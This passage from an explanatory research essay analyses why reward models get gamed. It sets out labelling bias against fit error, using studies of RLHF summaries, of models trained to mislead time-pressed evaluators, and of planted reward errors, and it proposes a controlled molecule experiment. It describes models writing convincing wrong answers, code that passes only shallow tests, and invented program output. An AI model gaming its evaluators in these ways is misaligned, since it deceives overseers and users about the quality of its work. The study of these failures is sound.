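A control scorer only estimates how the labellers would judge a gamed output, but a developer can also show the output to the people who made the training labels, under the original conditions. The developer then shows it to a better-informed judge, whose verdict stands in for true quality. If the labellers reject an output that scored highly, the test has found fit error, and if they approve it but the better-informed judge rejects it, the test has found labelling bias.

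### Sorting 200 outputs

Suppose the service in the deposit case has optimised its model until quality fell. It samples 200 of the new replies, all of which the scorer predicts labellers will approve. Five of the original labellers judge each reply in the usual few minutes, and the majority decides. A tenancy lawyer then judges the same replies, taking as long as she needs.

| | Lawyer approves | Lawyer rejects |
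|---|---|---|
| **Labellers approve** | 64 | 46 |
| **Labellers reject** | 10 | 80 |

The lawyer rejects 126 replies. The scorer failed to predict the labellers' judgement on 80 of these, which count as fit errors, and predicted it correctly on the other 46, which show labelling bias. In 10 cases the labellers rejected a good reply, and a fit error happened to cancel their mistake.

Some of these errors would have occurred without optimisation, so the service also needs a sample from before it. Suppose that 200 equally high-scoring replies from the original model included 20 bad replies that labellers approved and 24 that they rejected. Optimisation then added 26 approved and 56 rejected bad replies, so fit error accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. Removing the fit error might prevent a larger or smaller share of the damage, because optimisation would then favour other replies.

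Counting majorities also discards the size of each error, which average ratings keep. The labellers gave the warm, wrong reply an average of 0.55, so with a pass mark of 0.5 it would count as labelling bias. Yet a scorer that fit the labels perfectly would have ended that gaming.

The test needs several labellers per output, because a single labeller can disagree with most of the others. If 40 per cent of labellers would approve a reply, a single labeller drawn at random approves it 40 per cent of the time, even though most would reject it. The majority of a panel of five approves it 32 per cent of the time, and the majority of a panel of 25 does so 15 per cent of the time. In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.

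### Summaries that the labellers rejected

Stiennon and colleagues ran the first half of this test by asking labellers to judge summaries optimised increasingly hard against the scorer. Approval rose and then fell. These labellers came from the same closely supervised pool that had supplied the scorer's training data, so their rejection of the most optimised summaries suggests an error in fitting the labels. The team blames the scorer's limited capacity and the small, narrow set of comparisons it learned from.

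The curve extended to a model 250 nats from its starting model, far more heavily optimised than the team's final summarisers, which were at 14 to 18 nats. A typical summary from that model was about 10¹⁰⁸ times more likely than under the starting model, so the labelled data almost certainly contained nothing like it.

The team also found a fit error without heavy optimisation. Labellers made small edits that improved summaries, and other people and the scorers then compared the edited versions with the originals. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the larger scorer rated it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time. The larger scorer therefore overvalued length by its labellers' standard.

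The curve is less informative about labelling bias, because it has no separate measure of true quality. Researchers and labellers usually agreed about ordinary summaries, but comparing two summaries from the same optimised model was harder, and agreement fell to about 65 per cent both among researchers and between researchers and the least proficient labellers. Some of the early rise in approval could therefore have been undeserved.

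### Answers that hurried readers approved

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured true quality separately. They trained one model to answer questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Readers working without time limits had already established the correct answers. They trained another model to write programs, and counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

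The team then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Stories, task-specific scorer | Stories, general scorer | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
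| Training reward | Scorer trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments | Scorer trained on chat users' preferences | Whether the program passed the two easiest tests |
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

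Correctness barely improved in any of the three conditions. To keep the last row fair, the team counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

The program result supports the label explanation most clearly, because the reward was a fixed rule and there was no neural network to misjudge the programs. Wen and colleagues chose the rule after a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, the model's incorrect programs often passed the three to five tests that evaluators wrote themselves, which were not part of its training. The model had learned to write programs that could pass shallow checks by either a rule or a person.

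The evaluators who approved wrong answers about the stories had not labelled the scorers' training data, so their approval is not direct evidence of labelling bias. The task-specific labels came from people in another study who had no time limit, and the general ones came from chat users comparing answers to their own questions. Even before the model was trained, the evaluators were wrong on more than 40 per cent of two-way choices. They did worse than chance when judging the model trained on the task-specific scorer.

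Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Accuracy improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than in the main experiment. This result confirms that the flawed rewards were responsible, but it doesn't separate labelling bias from fit error, because training on correctness removes both. Training on the evaluators' own verdicts would have removed only the fit error.

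### A dispute about the missing stories

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, challenges the story results. During training, both scorers received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. The model being trained received only the opening of each story, and according to GPT-4o about 88 per cent of these openings lacked the information needed to settle the question. The model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the scorer could not identify it.

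Chandna and colleagues reran the general-scorer experiment, giving both the language model and the scorer the full story. They also used a newer language model, had it reason before answering and changed the scorer's instructions. Accuracy after training reached 72 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent in the original. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They say reward hacking had already disappeared even with the shortened stories, but they count it only when accuracy falls, and a rising score with stalled accuracy would also be gaming.

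In a reply published with the critique, the original team says it deliberately withheld the stories from the task-specific scorer to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues answer that the human judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

A scorer that cannot see the story makes fit errors for the same reason as the robot scorer that could not detect food. But the evaluators had the story and still approved many of the wrong answers, so the finding about hurried readers still holds. The critique casts doubt on whether a model that could have answered correctly would have learned to persuade instead. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and they tested only one of the three conditions. They found milder cuts in the programming experiment, where the model did not see the whole problem about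 a third of the time. They would be somewhat surprised if these cuts explained most of that result.

### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

Checking a summary was much easier than checking an answer about a story. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries were meant to be under 48 tokens, and the posts they summarised had at most 512. A story of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so labellers with three minutes could read only a fifth of it and could not catch an error about the rest.

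To exploit that weakness, a model must be able to write wrong answers that look right. Before training, Wen and colleagues' story model sometimes argued for one answer then switched to the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Their programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, which made evaluators rely more on their tests. A less capable model has fewer ways to mislead people, so heavy optimisation may instead push it towards text that only the scorer rates highly.

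The amount of optimisation probably matters too. In the summary experiment, approval rose and then fell as optimisation increased, and Wen and colleagues may have observed only the rising part of a similar curve. Much stronger training might have produced arguments that even a hurried reader would reject.

Each study was also better equipped to detect the cause it found. Stiennon and colleagues compared the scorer with its labellers, which can reveal fit error but not labelling bias. Wen and colleagues tested for human error by comparing human verdicts with the truth, but this gave less information about the scorer. Even with the general scorer, evaluators rejected about 30 per cent of the wrong answers after training. If the scorer had rated those answers highly, its ratings were fit errors.

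### When the verdicts are hard to interpret

Labellers may change their standards when they see strange outputs. A labeller who approved of a warm opening when it was rare will probably start to distrust it after reading 20 replies that use it. Mixing gamed outputs with ordinary ones, without saying which is which, reduces this problem. Stiennon and colleagues checked for gradual drift by including comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches. The labellers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

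A different pool of people may have a different label target. After a trial, Wen and colleagues dropped 10 of their 45 original readers, including some who blindly agreed with the model. They also dropped 10 of their 20 programmers for cheating or carelessness. Ordinary, unscreened labellers might have approved even more wrong answers.

A better judge may not exist, or may be hard to recognise. Wen and colleagues chose tasks whose answers they could check automatically. For summaries, researchers often disagreed, although their agreement rose to about 95 per cent when they discussed the comparisons. Discussion may correct mistakes, but it may also lead people to agree without making their judgements more accurate.

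Labellers can also be right when their verdict looks wrong. Stiennon and colleagues were surprised that their labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary. They examined the 20 of 143 cases where this preference was strongest. In 13, the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information not in the article. A developer who trusted the reference summaries would have mistaken these verdicts for labelling bias.

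### What repeated relabelling can repair

To remedy the gaming, a developer can add the new verdicts to the training data, fit a new scorer and optimise again. Each round fills gaps in the data's coverage around the outputs the optimiser has just produced. Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of scorers this way. They recorded how much of the labelled data came from optimised models and how far those models had moved from their starting points.

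| Scorer | Comparisons | Comparisons with at least one optimised summary | Furthest optimised model labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | About 10,800 | None | None |
| Second | About 41,900 | About 4,200 | 1.2 nats |
| Third | About 47,100 | About 9,000 | 3.2 nats |
| Fourth | About 64,800 | About 24,000 | 19.0 nats |

The curve that ended in rejected summaries used the third scorer. Nearly a fifth of that scorer's comparisons already included optimised summaries, but none came from a model more than 3.2 nats from its starting point, so they offered little protection at 250 nats. The final summarisers, at 14 and 18 nats, stayed within the distance covered by the fourth scorer's labels. Relabelling therefore seems to extend the range in which a scorer is useful, without making it safe to optimise indefinitely. How much it helped is unclear, because the later scorers also had more data overall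 and better training settings.

New labels from the same people can't correct their shared mistakes. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers collected labels while the models trained, including 60,000 for summarisation. The models became "smart copiers" that mostly reproduced whole sentences from the source. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the labellers preferred copied text and rated the summaries highly, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. New labels therefore kept reinforcing the copying.

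In the deposit example, relabelling would train the next scorer to give lower scores to the 90 replies that the labellers rejected. If the other 110 kept their high scores, the share of bad replies among the high scorers would fall from 63 to 42 per cent. But the labellers approve all 46 of the remaining bad replies, so their labels would no longer reveal a problem, and further optimisation could make such replies more common. Wang and colleagues describe a similar risk, that models and their evaluators may adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

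Bringing in the lawyer between rounds would correct both kinds of error, but her time is expensive. She could read only the 110 replies that the labellers approved and still find all 46 bad ones. The service would lose the 10 good replies that the labellers rejected, unless she also checked a sample of the rejections.

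## An experiment that could separate the explanations

Relabelling shows what was wrong with the outputs one scorer rated highest, but not what would have happened with better labels or a more robust network. To find that out, researchers have to change the labels and the scorer separately, then together. The nearest existing experiment did this with random label noise instead of bias.

### Noisy labels and ensembles

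In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues adapted the gold-scorer design. Their gold scorer had 7 billion parameters, and their main learned scorers had 44 million. They labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts twice, once with every label correct and once with a random 25 per cent reversed. For each set of labels, they optimised against single scorers and against ensembles of five scorers that differed only in random seed.

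They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. For example, if five scorers give one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another answer 1.5, the first answer ranks higher by the average, 2 to 1.5. The second ranks higher by the lowest score, and also by the average with a penalty of half the variance, which reduces the first answer's score to 0.

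| | Correct labels | 25% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in final quality from using an ensemble, best-of-12,500 | Up to about 30% | Up to about 75% |
| How often the variance-penalised ensemble beat a single scorer, best-of-12,500 | 57.2% | 58.2% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 60.2% | 63.0% |

Best-of-n led to no gaming with the lowest score or the variance penalty, but it did with the plain average when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the variance penalty also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent gaming. A single scorer trained on noisy labels needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which greatly reduced quality.

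The gains of 30 and 75 per cent are measured from different baselines, so the rise does not by itself show that noisy labels and a single scorer make each other worse. If single scorers reached a quality of 1.0 with correct labels and 0.4 with noisy ones, an ensemble that added 0.3 in both cases would produce these same percentages. The win rates, which do not have this problem, hardly differ between the two columns.

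Label noise made gaming easier to see. With correct labels, Coste and colleagues had difficulty seeing it under best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* repeated the setup with four training sets of 10,000 to 80,000 examples, each with and without noise, and found that gaming was also easier to see with less data.

### Why random noise cannot stand in for bias

Neither experiment contained any labelling bias. When a random quarter of the labels are wrong, the better answer still wins three comparisons in four, so a scorer that learned the average verdict would rank every answer correctly. Random label noise and poor training of the scorer therefore both cause fit error, and varying them together does not test whether biased labels cause the gaming.

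An optimiser can also learn to trigger a consistent error, but not a random one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two language models on sums with several decimal numbers. They planted different errors in the program that rewarded correct answers. The table shows how often each model answered new questions correctly after training.

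| Wrong answers that earned a reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those containing the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those containing the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did little harm even at a rate of 50 per cent. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models such errors with fixed rates. In its theory, as Egashira and colleagues summarise it, a model can learn perfectly as long as the program accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The rule that accepted near misses met this condition at the start. But the models learned to produce near misses, and by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer earned a reward.

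The two keywords had different effects because they changed the models' answers in different ways. A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. A consistent bias therefore does the most damage when the rewarded feature tends to come with bad answers.

The planted rule supplied the reward directly, so the score always equalled the label target. The experiment compared exact, random and biased labels without any fit error, and it supports the view that bias can be enough to cause gaming. It cannot measure how much worse the gaming would be with a learned scorer that made its own mistakes.

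### A design that varies both

A full experiment needs a task where the true quality of each output can be checked. Pang and colleagues chose Sudoku because spurious correlations are hard to control in real text, but a decision tree would probably struggle to judge a grid from its 81 cells. Molecules suit both trees and networks better. Researchers could write a program that uses an invented formula to calculate each molecule's true quality, from 0 to 1. The formula need not measure anything useful in medicine. A small language model would then write candidate molecules as text.

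Suppose the formula deducts 0.2 for any molecule that contains chlorine, and that a quarter of the labelled molecules do. The experiment would have four factors:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Labels | Exact; 0.4 too high for every molecule with chlorine; 0.4 too high for a random quarter of molecules |
| Scorer | Ordinary neural network; adversarially trained network; random forest |
| Coverage | Thin, with no labelled molecule above 30 atoms; filled, with larger molecules replacing some of the smaller ones |
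| Optimisation pressure | Best-of-n, with n from 1 to 4,096 |

The biased and random labels contain the same number of errors, of the same size. The random errors raise the average label of every molecule by 0.1, which doesn't change their ranking. The biased errors turn chlorine's deduction of 0.2 into an advantage of 0.2, so strong selection using a scorer that fitted them perfectly would lose about 0.2 in quality. The deduction is needed because if the formula ignored chlorine, the best molecule with chlorine in a large batch would be nearly as good as the best molecule overall, and even a large bias would do little harm.

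To harden a network, the researchers would search for small edits to molecules that raise its score without raising the label, and add the edited molecules to its training data. In the biased condition, these molecules must have biased labels too. Otherwise hardening would also correct the labels, and the researchers could not separate the effects of the two repairs. The ordinary network and the forest should receive the same number of extra molecules, chosen at random, so that all the scorers have the same amount of training data.

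The first three factors give 18 combinations. Varying the pressure requires no further training, because researchers can reuse one large batch for every n. If they sort N candidates from the lowest score to the highest, the candidate in position i wins a random draw of n with probability

C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four candidates and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Averaging true quality with these weights gives the expected quality of the winner, a method that Coste and colleagues also used. Since best-of-n seldom finds rare adversarial examples, the researchers should repeat the experiment with genetic search, which can move further from what the generator would write.

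Before optimisation, the experimenters should match the scorers on held-out accuracy, measured against each condition's label target. They should also match them on molecules with chlorine and on large molecules, because overall accuracy can hide specific weaknesses. In tests by Luo and colleagues, Robometer scored a success above a failure in 85.0 per cent of random pairs of robot attempts, but in only 53.9 per cent of pairs where the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer. Equal accuracy will not make scorers equally hard to game, even within one type, so each combination needs many seeds. Among the five single scorers that Coste and colleagues trained without noise, the one with the highest validation loss was not gamed, while some with lower losses were.

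The researchers should also record how much the scorers disagree before optimisation, since the forests in the molecule experiments already disagreed at that stage. In the ensemble experiments, the variance between scorers started much higher with noisy labels than with correct ones. This variance then grew about two and a half times with noisy labels and almost three times with correct ones when the generator optimised the average score.

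Afterwards, the program can relabel every winning molecule with both the label target and the true quality. This step is essential because scores alone cannot reveal labelling bias. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a similar point for training with an automatic checker. Even a complete record of the outputs, rewards and gradients has the same distribution whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so no monitor can tell from it which is the case.

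### Parts that researchers have run

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* added a bias to the score and varied its size. If a second judge finds a chosen feature in an answer, the answer's score rises by α, an amount the researchers set. Because no scorer has to learn this bias, the researchers can control it more exactly than they could with biased labels, but the experiment also cannot show how a scorer's own errors would change the result.

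*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) varied the scorer while keeping the preference data the same. Its hardened 3-billion-parameter scorer was almost as accurate as the ordinary one on standard tests (62.9 against 63.3 per cent). Simple edits such as swapped letters or deleted words could lift a rejected answer above the preferred one in 62.7 per cent of cases with the hardened scorer, compared with 93.3 per cent with the ordinary one. The paper also trained generators against 8-billion-parameter scorers. A language-model judge preferred the generator trained with the hardened scorer in 46.3 per cent of comparisons and the other in 42.6 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference, with the rest tied. Since accuracy was nearly equal, this result suggests that robustness matters separately from accuracy,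 but the experiment had no independent measure of truth and did not vary the labels.

Bukharin and colleagues did use a gold scorer in their adversarial training, but no biased labels. Evidence on scorers that are not neural networks is thinner. Egashira and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared fixed rules with language models for marking mathematical answers. The language models were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to game, and training against them gave worse results. But fixed rules are not learned from labels, so they cannot replace a random forest trained on the same data as the networks.

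None of these studies crossed biased labels with ordinary and hardened scorers, which is the comparison that would separate the two explanations.

### A worked result

Let the loss of quality be the gap between selecting on true quality and selecting on the score, from the same batches. Suppose that with filled coverage and n = 4,096, the average losses are:

| | Exact labels | Biased labels |
|---|---|---|
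| Hardened network | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary network | 0.15 | 0.45 |

With the hardened network, biased labels add 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18 to the loss. With exact labels, the ordinary network adds 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13. If the two effects added up, the loss with biased labels and the ordinary network would be 0.02 + 0.18 + 0.13 = 0.33. The actual loss is 0.45, so the interaction is 0.12. This might happen if the bias steered selection towards molecules with chlorine and the ordinary network was especially unreliable on those.

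A developer who starts with both problems would gain 0.30 by correcting the labels alone and 0.25 by hardening the network alone. Doing both would gain 0.43 rather than the sum of 0.55, because either repair removes the interaction and the sum counts it twice. As in the normal model of selection, the loss can be divided between the two causes in more than one way. Splitting the interaction equally attributes 0.24 to the labels and 0.19 to the network, but that split is only a convention.

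The interaction also depends on whether losses are compared as ratios or differences. As a ratio, the loss rises 10-fold with biased labels in the hardened network but only 3-fold in the ordinary one, so the two problems appear to weaken each other. Differences are better here because a developer cares how much quality a repair would recover. Also, if the two effects simply multiplied, the combined loss would be 1.5, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

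Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating an average. If losses vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, then 25 seeds per combination give each average a standard error of 0.02. The interaction combines four independent averages, so its standard error is twice as large, or 0.04. An interaction of 0.12 would then be three standard errors from zero. With five seeds per combination, it would be about 1.3 standard errors from zero, which could easily be chance.

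### What each outcome would favour

| Result under strong optimisation | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Biased labels cause a large loss with every scorer, and random errors cause little | Biased labels |
| With exact labels and filled coverage, the ordinary network loses much more than the hardened network and the forest | A fragile network |
| With exact labels, all three scorers lose quality when coverage is thin and little when it is filled | Gaps in the labelled data |
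| Random errors cost about as much as biased ones | Noise that the scorers failed to average out |
| The loss is large only when biased labels and an ordinary network occur together | Both causes are needed |
| Biased labels and an ordinary network each cause a large loss without the other | Either cause is enough by itself |
| The loss is large even with exact labels, filled coverage and a hardened network | Fit error that hardening does not reach, such as missing inputs |

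The invented result fits the sixth row, with an added interaction. A forest averages the labels it was trained on, so unlike a network, it can never give a score above the highest of them. If the forest lost less quality, the reason might be this ceiling rather than a lower sensitivity to small edits. Testing small edits directly on all three scorers would help distinguish the two.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that some reward errors only slow training, so the researchers would also have to check that any loss of quality came from gaming.

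### Threats to the result

Hardening may make a scorer too cautious as well as more robust. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that a scorer trained to be too cautious underrates good outputs, which a generator then avoids. The loss of those outputs would count against the hardened network and could hide a real benefit. Hardening may also be incomplete. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of attacks that replaced words with plausible alternatives only from 99.3 to 97.0 per cent. So even if hardening made no difference to gaming, the network might still be fragile in ways that the hardening had missed.

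Generators trained with the hardened scorers also stayed closer to their starting model, so some of their advantage may have come from weaker optimisation. Best-of-n avoids this problem because n fixes the KL divergence from the starting model, but an experiment with reinforcement learning should compare generators at equal KL divergence.

A scorer may also fit biased labels more accurately than labels with random errors, because adding 0.4 for chlorine is a simple rule and random errors have no rule to learn. With a subtler bias, the scorer could learn only part of it. To check how much of the bias the scorer learned, the researchers could compare its scores for molecules that differ only in chlorine. After training on the biased labels, it should score the molecule with chlorine 0.2 higher. If the difference were only 0.05, the experiment would have tested a much weaker bias than planned.

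An invented formula might not behave like human judgement. Egashira and colleagues caution that real checkers may have several interacting faults. They found the same broad pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model, but a small model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so rewarding that word did not harm it. The result could change with the generator even if the labels and scorer stayed the same. Researchers can test whether a finding carries over by predicting the result on a new task before running it. Luo and colleagues did this with a robot that stacked cubes. They used its behaviour before training to predict which of three arrangements would lead it to stack the wrong cube more often. The rate rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

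The answer may also depend on how hard the researchers optimise. Suppose that at n = 16 the four losses in the worked example were 0.01 with neither problem, 0.10 with biased labels alone, 0.03 with an ordinary network alone and 0.13 with both. Biased labels would then add 0.09, the ordinary network 0.02 and the interaction 0.01. A team that tested only n = 16 would attribute most of the added loss to the labels, although at n = 4,096 the network's share is nearly as large as the labels' share.

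Longer training can also reverse a result. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded wrong answers containing "python" only 80 per cent of the time, one model began to collapse but started to recover after about step 100. Moya and colleagues identify an opposing effect, in which training can push more strongly towards wrong answers as they make up a larger share of the accepted ones. The researchers should therefore report the two effects and the interaction at every level of optimisation, rather than choose a single stopping point after seeing the results.
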